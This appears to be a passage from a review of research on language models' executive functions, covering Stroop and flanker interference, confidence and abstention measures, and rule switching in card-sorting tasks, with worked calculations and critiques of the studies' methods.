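The clearest result comes from the Stroop task, where models got 44.5% of incongruent trials wrong. In about five out of six of those mistakes, they gave the written word. Models that were guessing or confused about colours would have spread their mistakes across more answers. Every model family showed more interference than humans did, though the excess was much smaller in the largest models.

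It is less certain what the models failed to hold back. The human Stroop effect is usually explained by reading being more automatic than naming colours, but that explanation does not apply when a written label replaces the ink. Something evidently made the models favour the distracting word, but it could have been the word's position in the prompt or uncertainty about which of the two words to report. Swapping the order of the two words and renaming them would help to distinguish these explanations from a habit that the model failed to override.

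The average flanker result is also misleading, because it understates the effect of conflict by including models that may have been guessing. Only 18 of the 54 models did reliably better than chance when all the arrows pointed the same way. A model that guesses will get about half the trials right whether or not the arrows agree, so it appears immune to distraction. Among the 18 models that did beat chance, the effect of conflict was 31.9 percentage points larger than in humans.

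On go/no-go, models and people made false alarms at similar rates on average, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 6.5 points fewer in models to 19.1 points more, so the data don't rule out a considerable difference. The causes may also differ, because people make false alarms partly from responding quickly, while the models had no deadline. Nine of the models didn't press reliably more often on go trials than on no-go trials, so their false alarms probably occurred because they failed to do the task at all. None of the nine largest models without built-in thinking made any false alarms.

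Hou and colleagues did not test closed models such as GPT and Claude, so these findings don't extend to them. Since no people took the text versions, some of the Stroop gap may also come from the text format.

### Calculating d′

In go/no-go tasks, d′ compares the rate of presses on go trials (hits) with the rate on no-go trials (false alarms). A perfect hit rate has an infinite z-value, so Hou and colleagues add 0.5 to the number of presses and 1 to the number of trials, and keep each rate between 0.001 and 0.999.

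Suppose a model has 50 trials of each kind, and presses on 45 go trials and 10 no-go trials.

hit rate = (45 + 0.5) / (50 + 1) = 0.892

false-alarm rate = (10 + 0.5) / (50 + 1) = 0.206

d′ = z(0.892) − z(0.206) = 1.24 − (−0.82) = 2.06

The correction limits d′ to a maximum that depends on the number of trials. A flawless model scores 4.67 with 50 trials of each kind and 6.18 with 500. Researchers therefore can't compare the d′ of two nearly perfect models unless both had the same number of trials.

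d′ also excludes a model's general readiness to press, which is what the test-taker has to restrain in go/no-go. A model with 98% hits and 30% false alarms has a d′ of about 2.6, and so does a model with 90% hits and 10% false alarms, even though the first model's false-alarm rate is three times as high. The false-alarm rate should therefore appear next to d′.

### Interference in vision-language models

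Larger experiments with images have produced a more favourable view of models. In *Machine Psychophysics*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 108 vision-language models on a Stroop task and two flanker tasks, one with letters and one with numbers. On each trial, the model saw a single item and chose between two answers.

Conflict lowered accuracy on all three tasks. Luo and colleagues report that some models performed at chance, some did well until the cues conflicted, and some were nearly perfect. Most models with roughly 3 to 30 billion parameters were almost perfect on congruent trials but scored below chance on incongruent ones, which is good evidence of a prepotent response.

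To challenge the best models, Luo and colleagues added "squared" versions of each task, which contain a second conflict. In squared Stroop, the model might see the word RED in blue ink and have to choose the option whose meaning matches that ink. The options could be BLUE in red ink, which is correct, and RED in blue ink, which is identical to the target. The model has to use the target's ink and ignore its meaning, then do the reverse for the options. GPT-4o handled the standard conflicts but still had trouble with these.

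Luo and colleagues also tested the component skills separately, for example by asking for the colour of a square or the meaning of a single word. The models averaged 85% on these control tasks, which Luo and colleagues call at or near ceiling. They conclude that conflict, rather than poor vision or reading, caused the errors in the main tasks. Poor vision can't explain scores below chance, but with an average of 85%, some models could still have failed for simpler reasons, so it would be safer to check each model against its own control results.

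Luo and colleagues infer from these findings that some form of human-like executive function has emerged in the models. The drop in accuracy under conflict can't support this by itself, because it shows that the distracting response was strong, whereas control would prevent the drop. The top models' success on both kinds of trial is better evidence, though a model would also succeed if the word had never triggered a competing response.

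A later paper by much the same team, *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), refines the comparison with people by likening model size to the time a person has to process an item. In some human experiments, participants must answer at a fixed moment after seeing the stimulus. With very little time they guess, with slightly more they tend to give the distracting response, and with enough time they usually answer correctly. Wang and colleagues found a similar sequence across 47 models on difficult conflicts, with small models scoring at chance and larger ones below it.

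The dip is useful evidence, because a general improvement in ability would normally raise accuracy rather than push it below chance. The analogy between a larger model and a person taking longer over a hard item is weaker, because the larger model is a different system with different training. To show that extra computation resolves conflict, researchers would need to vary the computation within one model, for instance by allowing it more or less written reasoning.

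Wang and colleagues also test models on more than coloured words. They put the label "skateboard" on a photograph of a tennis racket, or show a giraffe in the ocean and ask about its natural habitat. For many items they make two versions of the same picture, such as a car with the text "This is a truck" and the same car with "This is a car". Only the wording differs between the versions, so a difference in accuracy must come from what the text says.

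### Why the studies reach different conclusions

GPT-4o did well on the standard conflicts used by Luo and colleagues and very badly on the long lists used by Patel and colleagues. Both results can be right, because the tests required different things of the model.

| | Patel and colleagues | Hou and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroop item | Image of up to 40 words | Written word and written colour label | Image of one word |
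| Response | All the colours in the list | One answer in a fixed format | Choice between two answers |
| Models | A few closed models | 54 open-weight models | 108 open and closed models |
| Main weakness | Earlier answers may influence later ones | Both cues are text | A good score may reflect weak habits |

With one word, the instruction is recent and there are no earlier answers. With forty, the model has to keep following the instruction while it names colour after colour. A person can fail at this too, but the failure involves maintaining a goal and keeping one's place as well as inhibition. The single words are therefore probably a better measure of inhibition itself than the long lists, which measure more of the ability to sustain a task.

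Studies also differ in their instructions. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* used an ambiguous question, which most models answered by reporting the word, and their results on mismatched images depended strongly on the wording. The prompt in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* includes the instruction "Do not read what the words say." Reporting the word is a failure to follow that instruction, but it may be a reasonable interpretation of the ambiguous question.

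Part of the dispute is about interpretation. Patel and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both found that models, like people, did worse when a word and its ink color disagreed. Patel and colleagues focus on what happened as conflicting items accumulated and infer that control is missing, while Luo and colleagues focus on the resemblance to people and on the models that succeeded, and infer that control has emerged. The evidence supports a narrower claim than either. Many models have a strong tendency to report the written word, and some can override it on a single item, but the older models that Patel and colleagues tested could not keep doing so through a long list.

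### What a fairer test would look like

A fairer test would first check that each model can read plain words, name the colour of X strings and answer a few questions about the instructions. If a model failed any of these checks, its Stroop score would not count as a measure of inhibition. People would take the same version as the models, whether in text or images.

Next, the tester would measure each model's habit by presenting the conflicting items with a neutral question, and keep only the items on which the model favours the distracting answer. Different models might therefore be tested on different items. A model that habitually reads the word might take a Stroop test, while LLaVA, which has little preference between the word and the ink colour, would need another kind of conflict. The tester would then give an explicit instruction in several wordings and present each item in a new conversation.

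Suppose a model gives the written word on 80 of 100 items when the question is neutral. When told to name the ink colour, it answers correctly on 60 of those 80, gives the word on 16 and gives some other colour on 4. It has overridden its habit on 75% of the 80 items, and the habit accounts for 20% of its answers. If it also gets 5% of the X strings wrong, the other 5% of its answers are about what errors in colour naming alone would produce. An accuracy score of 75% would not distinguish between the two kinds of mistake.

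A separate part of the test would use long lists, in three versions. In the first, the model would see its own earlier answers. In the second, the tester would replace those answers with correct ones. In the third, the tester would repeat the instruction before every word. If accuracy recovered with the correct answers, the main problem would be that earlier errors cause later ones. If it recovered with the repeated instruction, the main problem would be that the model loses track of the goal. If accuracy stayed low in all three versions, Patel's claim that the instruction can't suppress the word would be much stronger.

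The tester should also use conflicts that don't involve colour words, such as mislabelled objects or a request to break a familiar rhyme. A developer could train a model specifically for the Stroop task, which Patel expects would work, but the new score would be weak evidence of whether the model can inhibit other habits. Unfamiliar conflicts would show whether the training had improved the model's inhibition or only its colour naming.

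## Whether models monitor their own answers and act on what they find

A model that fails to hold back a habitual answer can still limit the damage if it detects that the answer is probably wrong and withdraws it. Researchers test for this ability by asking the model how confident it is, reading the probability it gave to its answer, and observing what it does when it can withdraw the answer, bet on it or ask for help. These measures often disagree, and how they disagree gives some idea of where self-monitoring fails.

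### Three measures of the same five answers

Suppose a model answers five questions, with these invented results.

| Answer | Result | Stated confidence | Probability of the answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Right | 90% | 0.95 | Keep |
| B | Right | 80% | 0.85 | Keep |
| C | Right | 60% | 0.70 | Withdraw |
| D | Wrong | 80% | 0.65 | Keep |
| E | Wrong | 50% | 0.40 | Withdraw |

The type-2 AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one, which makes six pairs here. A pair scores 1 if the right answer has the higher confidence, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the wrong answer has the higher confidence. On stated confidence, A beats both wrong answers, B ties with D and beats E, and C loses to D and beats E:

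AUROC = (2 + 1.5 + 1) / 6 = 0.75

Every right answer has a higher probability than every wrong one, so the AUROC for probability is 1. The model's decisions about which answers to withdraw separate right from wrong much less well. It withdraws one of its two wrong answers (50%) and one of its three right ones (33%), a difference of only 17 percentage points. These are the two answers in which it states the least confidence. Withdrawing the two with the lowest probability would have removed both wrong answers and kept all three right ones.

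A model that gave 60% confidence every time would be perfectly calibrated on these five questions, because it got 60% of them right. But all six pairs would be ties, so its AUROC would be 0.5.

The AUROC also depends partly on how good the test-taker is at the questions, which complicates comparisons between models and people. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a measure that corrects for this, called the M-ratio. It is meta-d′ divided by d′, where d′ is how well someone does the task and meta-d′ is how well their confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones, on the same scale. Someone with a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.2 has an M-ratio of 0.6, so their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well than it could, given how well they do the task. Most of the results below do not include this correction.

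### Stated confidence leaves out information the model has

Hou and colleagues gave the 54 open-weight models in CogBattery two-choice questions and asked for a confidence rating with each answer. On average, the models got 65.9% right and reported 85.9% confidence, while the people in the comparison study were more accurate and less confident. The models' AUROC was 0.573, against 0.714 for people. 47 of the 54 models scored below the human AUROC, as did every model family on average.

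Some of this gap may come from the models knowing fewer of the answers. The gap also seems to shrink as models get larger. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, the average AUROC was 0.026 below the human figure, although nine models are too few to show that the gap has closed.

To test whether the models lacked information about their mistakes, Hou and colleagues reran the 51 models that answer without a thinking stage and read the probabilities each model gave to the two options. They rescaled each pair of probabilities to add up to 1, so 0.6 and 0.2 became 0.75 and 0.25. In the 41 models where they could read both probabilities on at least half of the items, the AUROC was 0.763 for these probabilities and 0.569 for the models' stated confidence on the same items. Probability did better than stated confidence in 39 of the 41 models.

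Hou and colleagues chose the half-of-items requirement after seeing the data, and it makes the result look somewhat better. Without it, the AUROC across all 48 models for which they could calculate one was 0.705, about the same as for people. With or without the requirement, the models' probabilities contained a lot of information about which answers were wrong, and most of it was missing from their ratings. Within a typical model, the correlation between probabilities and ratings was only 0.16.

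These results don't show that the models monitor themselves as well as people do. The human figure comes from what people reported, whereas the experimenters measured the model's processing from outside to get the probabilities. A low probability also shows only that the model had weak support for its answer. A judge, for example, may hesitate between two verdicts without ever thinking "I could be wrong about this." The model is monitoring itself only if some part of it detects that weakness and uses it as information about the answer.

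### Bets that follow the label

Asking models to bet on their answers does not always get around the problem of poor ratings. When the CogBattery models took the hidden-grammar test and bet one or two sweets on each answer, 37 of the 54 placed the same bet every time (29 always low, eight always high). Gemma 3 27B classified 86.7% of the strings correctly but always bet low.

Hou and colleagues suspected that models were choosing a label rather than an amount, so in the rerun they labelled the bets A and B, then swapped the labels. Of the 51 models, 30 chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, whichever amount it stood for. Only seven reliably switched letters to keep the same amount. They conclude that the constant bets mostly reflect a preference for a label.

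The rerun included 36 of the models that had always placed the same bet. A modest majority of them, 21, showed the strong preference for a letter, so "mostly" is about right. Something else may explain the same behavior in the other 15. Always betting high can be sensible. With two options, a model should never be less than 50% confident in the one it picks, so if the bets pay even money, the larger bet is never the worse choice on average. Always betting low could come from caution.

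The ratings fail because they don't reflect information that exists in the model, whereas many of the bets fail because the amount never affected the choice. Those bets could not detect self-monitoring whether or not the model had it.

### Passing questions to a teammate

Ackerman tested 17 model versions, released between early 2024 and August 2025, in the Delegate Game, where a model can pass questions to a teammate. The game used science questions and obscure factual questions, each in multiple-choice and short-answer form.

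A top correlation of 0.3 between delegating a question and getting it wrong in an earlier test may sound poor, but this is a harsh measure, because a model can be sure of an answer that turns out to be wrong. It may then use its confidence perfectly and still keep the question. Ackerman therefore also compared delegation with the model's uncertainty in the earlier test. He measured this by entropy, which is low when one option has nearly all the probability and high when the probability is spread out:

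H = −Σ p ln p

If a model gives the four options on one question probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.17. If it gives the options on another question 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is about 1.28, close to the maximum of 1.39. A model that uses its own uncertainty should delegate the second question more readily. Most of the models for which Ackerman could read probabilities showed this tendency, and the strongest correlation was nearly 0.5.

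Few models gained much from delegating. A model that delegates well should produce a team that beats both the model alone and the teammate alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed this, by 5.4 percentage points on the science questions and 8.6 on the factual ones. Most teams did clearly worse than their better member alone.

Ackerman found several reasons for this. Some models were very reluctant to delegate, even to a teammate with a perfect record, and OpenAI's models were especially inclined to answer for themselves. A model could also change its answer between the earlier test and the game, as happened on nearly 30% of the questions it chose to answer, so its uncertainty may have changed too. Models also misread signs of difficulty, and several delegated more of the factual questions that called for a number, although they were better than average at those.

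A low score in the game can come from poor monitoring, a habit of answering everything or a wrong theory of what makes questions hard. Each problem would need a different fix. For instance, training a model to give better confidence ratings would do little to raise its score if it never hands over a question.

### Giving a different answer without seeing the first

Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game, examines whether a model can predict its own answers rather than judge how sure it is of them. The model sees a question it has answered before and is told, truthfully or not, that its answer was wrong. It then has to give a different answer without seeing the old one. To do this deliberately, it has to work out what it would normally say and avoid saying it.

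Models sometimes change their answers simply because the prompt has changed, so Ackerman also ran a neutral version in which the first answer had been "lost in transmission". He scored the extra changes as a share of the most that were possible:

score = (change rate in the game − neutral change rate) / (1 − neutral change rate)

If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 60% in the game, it scores 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5, which is about the highest score any model got.

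A model could also change its answers by guessing, by picking implausible options or by becoming more erratic. Ackerman checked for each of these in the models whose probabilities he could read. A model that guessed would score at chance on the questions it had first got wrong, but every model that changed more answers scored above chance on them. A model that picked implausible options would not favour its original second choice, and one that became more erratic would show higher entropy. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed more answers on both sets of multiple-choice questions in a way that none of these explanations accounted for.

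These three were not the models that stood out in the Delegate Game. Predicting one's own answer and judging whether it will be right therefore seem to be partly separate skills, and a single score for self-monitoring would mix them. Even the successful models kept many answers after being told those answers were wrong, which is strange if they can predict what they would say. Ackerman thinks they may simulate their own answers differently from people.

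### Whether confidence causes a model to abstain

Doubt and delegation could be correlated because hard questions produce both. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of doubt from that of difficulty in a four-phase experiment, reported in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They used GPT-4o, DeepSeek 671B, Qwen 80B and Gemma 3 27B, none of which is a current model.

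In the first phase, each model answered 1,000 factual questions with four options. Kumaran and colleagues recorded the probability of the chosen answer, adjusted so that it matched actual accuracy more closely, and separately asked the model to rate its confidence. In the second phase, the models received the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt stated that some questions might have no correct answer and recommended caution, although every question had a correct answer.

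GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. The probability it had given its answer in the first phase predicted this far better than the difficulty of the question, its subject matter or how easily Wikipedia could answer it. Kumaran and colleagues described the decision with a curve, roughly:

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + exp(4.87 × (confidence − 0.77)))

GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was 77%. By this formula, it would abstain on about 79% of questions when its confidence was 50%, and on about 35% when its confidence was 90%.

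Abstaining did not make the model much more reliable. It answered 63.7% of the questions correctly in the first phase, and 69.1% of those it still chose to answer once it could abstain. Assuming its underlying answers stayed the same, it abstained on about 63% of the questions it would have got wrong and 53% of those it would have got right. Its confidence clearly influenced its behaviour, but most of the answers it withheld would have been correct.

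The third phase was the main test of cause and effect. Kumaran and colleagues took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 with confidence and 25 without, and calculated the average difference in its activations between the two groups. They then added or subtracted this difference from Gemma's activations on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions without intervention, on 66.5% when they lowered its confidence as far as they could, and on 7.0% when they raised it.

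The effect is large, but its interpretation is less certain. Kumaran and colleagues defined confidence here as the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining. Gemma gives whichever option has the highest probability, so this difference also determines whether it abstains. The direction they found may therefore represent answering rather than abstaining as much as it represents confidence. In a further analysis, they attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in probability from abstaining to answering, but that shift is nearly the same thing as the decision.

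In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) ran a cleaner experiment on Gemma 4, a newer model. He took a direction connected with the model's confidence ratings from a stage before abstaining was possible or had been mentioned, and found that adding it changed whether the model later abstained. This is better evidence that something like confidence helps cause the decision, though he tested only one model.

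In the fourth phase of the earlier experiment, researchers instructed the model to answer only if its confidence was above a stated threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. The threshold and GPT-4o's own confidence had about equal influence on whether it answered, but it was far too cautious. At a threshold of about 46%, it abstained half of the time even when it was 80% confident.

At first, Gemma hardly responded to these instructions, abstaining on less than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues then tried 20 rewordings and chose the one that made Gemma always abstain at a threshold of 100%. With this wording, Gemma's abstentions did depend on its confidence.

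### Stated confidence predicts what a model will do

In all four models, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after Kumaran and colleagues controlled for the answer's probability, although it was worse than that probability at identifying wrong answers. Kumaran's later paper examines what the ratings measure, if they are poor measures of correctness.

He had models answer questions and rate their confidence without knowing that a choice would follow. Each model then saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to an imaginary user or say "I don't know". For each measure of confidence, he calculated one AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones and another for separating the answers the model stood by from those it gave up:

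gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness

Kumaran tested four models without reasoning on two sets of questions, which gave eight comparisons. Ratings in words such as "likely" were better at predicting what the model would do than whether it was right. The median gap between the two scores was 0.13 (a rating that scored 0.75 for decisions and 0.60 for correctness would have a gap of 0.15). For the answer's probability, the median gap was only 0.02.

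Such a gap could arise even if ratings were only rough estimates of correctness. If a model abstained whenever its rating fell below 70%, for example, the rating would predict the decision perfectly, however poor the estimate was. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that the answer's probability could account for. The remainder was almost useless for identifying wrong answers but still predicted abstention. He concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects how ready a model is to stand by its answer. He found the same pattern in ratings from four reasoning models.

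Given this, CogBattery's stated confidence ratings, which had a low AUROC, may be poor evidence of whether an answer is correct but still fairly good evidence of what the model will do next. This does little to help a user decide whether to trust an answer, because a model that stands by its mistakes will also tend to report high confidence in them.

### Keeping and withdrawing answers across 20 models

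The experiments so far mostly used factual questions and older models. Cacioli's Metacognitive Monitoring Battery is broader, with 524 items in six tasks covering learning, confidence, social reasoning, attention, executive functions and asking for help. He gave it to 20 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. After answering each item, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw its answer, then whether to bet on it. The main score, the withdraw delta, is the withdrawal rate for wrong answers minus the rate for right ones.

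Cacioli sorts the results into three profiles, using cut-offs he chose for convenience. Five models showed blanket confidence, keeping almost every answer. DeepSeek R1 showed blanket withdrawal: it withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers on the first five tasks, although it got every item right on four of those tasks. Eight models showed selective sensitivity, withdrawing wrong answers considerably more often than right ones. The remaining six did not fit a single profile across the tasks.

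Cacioli interprets blanket confidence as consistent with monitoring without control, but it is equally consistent with no monitoring. It can also be a reasonable policy. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the five models, made only 14 mistakes on the 362 items in the four tasks that he scored for simple accuracy. If it had withdrawn answers at random, it would have lost about 25 right answers for every mistake it removed.

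Cacioli also reports that the ranking by accuracy and the ranking by withdraw delta are largely inverted. Both rankings leave out DeepSeek R1.

| Model | Accuracy rank | Withdraw delta rank | Withdraw delta (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 1 | 9 | 14.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 19 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 1 | 39.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 2 | 31.6 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18 | 17 | 5.1 |

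Several models fit this description, but "inverted" is too strong for the whole set. An inversion would produce a strong negative correlation between accuracy and withdraw delta, but Cacioli reports a weak positive one of 0.16. His results support the more modest conclusion that accuracy barely predicts how well a model picks out its mistakes.

The ranking is also fragile, because the score depends on how models handle their mistakes and accurate models make few. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 86 of the 88 executive-function items right and had a withdraw delta of 93 points on that task, which is what it would get by withdrawing both wrong answers and six right ones. If it had kept one of the wrong answers, its score on the task would have dropped to 43 and its average by 10 points, enough to move it from first place to about fourth. The battery comes from a single-author preprint and each model took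 it only once, so nobody knows how much the rankings would change on a second attempt.

The sixth task tests whether models can judge a question before answering it. A model can answer directly for full credit if it is right, take a hint for half credit, or decline for quarter credit. Across the 20 models, the correlation between the withdraw delta and the share of questions answered directly was 0.17, with a 95% interval from −0.29 to 0.57. Cacioli suggests that judging an answer afterwards and choosing a strategy beforehand are separate abilities. One of his best examples is Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest withdraw delta but answered 71 of the 72 questions directly.

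This comparison can't show that the two abilities are separate, though they may well be. With these payoffs, a model with a better than even chance of being right does best by answering directly, however good the hint is. Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned about 91% of the available credit, so answering nearly everything was close to the best policy. The share of direct answers measures how often a model answers without a hint, whereas the withdraw delta measures how much more often it withdraws wrong answers than correct ones. A fair comparison would need a similar difference for the choice made before answering, such as how much more often the model asks for a hint on questions it would otherwise get wrong.

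### Whether monitoring has to guide control

Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026) argue in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* that monitoring counts as metacognitive only if the system can use what it tracks for later evaluation or control. A system that merely reports what it tracks does not meet this standard. Many researchers use a looser one and treat a confidence rating as metacognition in itself.

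Such a requirement makes sense because a model that has learned to write "I'm 90% sure" after every answer isn't monitoring anything. The requirement would also exclude information that only an outside observer can use. If nothing in a CogBattery model could respond to the probability of its answer, researchers could learn something about the model from an AUROC of 0.763, but that wouldn't show that the model monitors itself.

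It matters a great deal, though, whether monitoring must only be available for control or must actually change behaviour. A student in an oral exam who realises she has just given a wrong answer has monitored that answer, even if she has no chance to correct it. Nelson and Narens likewise treated monitoring and control as logically independent. If monitoring had to change behaviour, many models would not qualify as monitoring their answers. Liu and colleagues report that models can often predict their own success better than chance but generally don't reliably use those predictions to adapt their strategy.

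Ji and colleagues require only that the information be available for control, which avoids the problem with the student but is harder to test. With the first wording of the threshold instructions, Gemma 3 27B almost never abstained, and a tester who stopped there would have concluded that its confidence was not available for control. With another wording, it abstained according to its confidence. A positive result in one setting can show that the information is available, but a negative result may only mean that the prompt, the payoffs or a tendency to answer everything kept the model from using it.

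Including "evaluation" also makes the requirement looser than it first appears. If any rating a model gives its answer counts as evaluation, then even a rating that has no effect on what the model does would qualify, and the requirement excludes very little. Ji and colleagues mean something more demanding, such as treating doubt as a sign of risk, but a tester can confirm that only by finding an effect on what the model does next. In practice, the requirement works better as advice about testing than as a definition. A tester should look for an effect on behaviour under several wordings and payoffs before concluding that a model has no usable information about its mistakes.

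The effect also doesn't have to come from the model alone. Ji and colleagues allow different components of a system to do the monitoring and the control. For example, a simple program could withhold any answer whose probability is below 0.7. With the five invented answers, it would withhold only the two mistakes, although the model's own decisions about the same answers were poor.

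## Whether models can switch rules, and whether the model or its harness does it

Noticing a wrong answer helps a system only if it can then try something else, and card sorting tests whether it can. In an agent, the harness may do part of the switching, so a good score may not be due to the model alone.

### Two kinds of mistake in one game

Suppose a player has been sorting correctly by colour, and the rule has just changed to number. The four option cards are one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles.

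| Card to sort | Player's choice | Rule followed | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Three green circles | Two green stars | Colour | Wrong |
| 2. One blue star | Four blue circles | Colour | Wrong |
| 3. Four red crosses | Three yellow crosses | Shape | Wrong |
| 4. Two yellow triangles | Two green stars | Number | Right |
| 5–8. Four more cards | Correct each time | Number | Right |
| 9. Three blue triangles | One red triangle | Shape | Wrong |

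The player could not have avoided the mistake on card 1. On card 2, she keeps sorting by colour although the feedback has just counted against it, which is perseveration. Trying shape on card 3 is a sensible guess. On card 9, she abandons a rule that has just worked five times in a row, which is a failure to maintain set.

Researchers define perseverative errors differently. Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, count any error that follows the previous rule, including the unavoidable one on card 1. Haznitrama and colleagues would not count card 1, because there was not yet any evidence against colour, but would count card 9, because shape had already failed on card 3. Each method finds two perseverative choices in this game, but only card 2 is counted under both.

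The studies also define lapses differently. Hao and colleagues count a lapse only after at least five correct answers in a row, while Haznitrama and colleagues count one after three. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) defines the error as leaving the correct rule after positive feedback. Error rates from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

### Human-level scores with text and reasoning

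Hao and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old, on a 64-card version in which ten correct matches in a row complete a rule. The models saw either pictures or written descriptions, and either answered directly or reasoned step by step first. Each model took the test ten times in each condition. The table gives the average number of rules completed, out of a maximum of five.

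| Player | Pictures, direct | Text, direct | Pictures, reasoning | Text, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

Thirty healthy adults averaged 4.7. The claim of human-level flexibility therefore holds for all three models when they reason about text, but for none when they answer directly.

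In a separate check, Claude identified every colour, shape and number in the pictures, yet it completed almost no rules from pictures until it could reason, so poor vision doesn't explain its failures. Vision mattered more for the other two models, which completed about two fewer rules with pictures than with text even when they reasoned. Hao and colleagues think occasional misreadings disrupted these models' use of the rule. A model that misreads a card may be told "wrong" while following the right rule, and then abandon it.

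Scores also depended on a sentence in the prompt stating that the rule would never combine two attributes. Without it, Gemini fell from 4.8 rules to 2.6 and GPT-4o from 4.6 to 3.5, while Claude fell only from 5.0 to 4.7. A model that considers combinations has many more rules to eliminate, so some apparent inflexibility may be a reasonable response to a vaguer task.

Hao and colleagues tested whether the models were remembering the famous card test by replacing the cards with alien planets that differed in orbit, atmosphere and number of moons. The results hardly changed, so the researchers concluded that the models' flexibility is genuine. The new version rules out memorised cards, but the models could still have memorised a strategy, because the same strategy solves both versions.

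They also found that Claude made fewer perseverative errors than people, but the comparison can show little difference. Claude averaged 6.3 of these errors per game while completing five rules. Under their definition, each of the five rule changes normally produces one unavoidable error, so only about one error per game was avoidable.

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) likewise reports that all the models it tested except DeepSeek needed fewer rounds than people to complete the first rule. This is evidence of skill at discovering a rule rather than at switching rules, because the rule had not yet changed.

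### Newer models with uneven results

Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten newer models, all with reasoning. The table gives scores for eight of them on the easier version, where a perfect player scores about 0.83. The human scores come from people who could see the game's history, as the models could.

| Player | Text | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People with history | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
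| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| o4-mini | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| GLM 4.5V | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| GLM 4.6V | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.23 | 0.42 |

The best models are about as good as people at switching rules, which supports Hao and colleagues' claim, but the claim doesn't extend to vision-language models in general. Grok 4.1 Fast, o4-mini and GLM 4.5V struggle mostly because of the pictures. Pictures can't explain Qwen's difficulty, because it did better with them than with text.

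All the models in this group had a thinking stage, so its presence can't explain the differences between them. The prompt might explain some of them. Its instructions were to match cards by "an attribute", but they didn't rule out combinations, and in one sample transcript the model's first guess is "number and shape". The instructions also made the task easier than the standard test, because they explained that "incorrect" could mean the rule had changed and that the models should keep to an attribute for as long as it worked. The human participants also knew that the rule would change, which made their task easier too. No model appears in both studies, so it isn't possible to say how much each difference contributed.

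Models with similar scores can have different problems. GLM 4.5V scored 0.31 on a harder text version with a fourth attribute, and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.34 on the easier picture version. GLM had trouble dropping eliminated rules, following one on 68% of the turns where it could have done so, but it never lost a rule it had found. Grok followed an eliminated rule on only 20% of such turns, but it had trouble sticking to a rule it had found, making errors on 43% of its turns after finding one.

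### When earlier material crowds out the current task

Models can also have trouble switching when the change is explicit. Gupta, Sheth and colleagues studied conversations that move from one task to another in *LLM Task Interference* (2024), using five datasets and 15 task combinations. Many switches significantly lowered performance on the new task, although the model only had to follow the latest message.

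The size of this effect depends on the baseline. Gupta and colleagues compared performance after a switch with performance in a fresh conversation. *Multimodal Task Interference* (2026), which extends the work to images, compares it with performance after examples of the same task. Suppose a model gets 70% right in a fresh conversation, 80% after examples of the same task and 72% after a different task. The first comparison shows no interference. The second shows a relative loss of 10%, but at least part of that loss comes from the lack of relevant examples, not from difficulty in switching.

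Old information can also interfere within a single task. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream of updates and asked for the latest value of each item. With one item, for example, if a patient's blood pressure is given as 120, then 128, then 125, the correct answer is 125. The main experiment used 46 items in random order, each with 3 to 400 values.

Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of updates:

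accuracy ≈ a − b ln(n)

Here n is the number of updates per item, and a and b depend on the model. Accuracy falls by as many percentage points between 10 and 20 updates as between 200 and 400. At 400 updates, accuracy had fallen to zero for all but one of the medium-sized models, while the largest remained fairly accurate. When interference was low, the errors were mostly values that the item had held shortly before. With more interference, the models gave older values, and eventually values that had never appeared.

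Wang and Sun checked that long prompts weren't the real cause by keeping the length fixed and varying how many items the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was almost perfect with two items and below 5% with all 46. This makes prompt length an unlikely explanation, but reporting 46 values is also a much larger task than reporting two, so interference may not explain the whole drop. Telling models to forget or ignore the old values helped only slightly.

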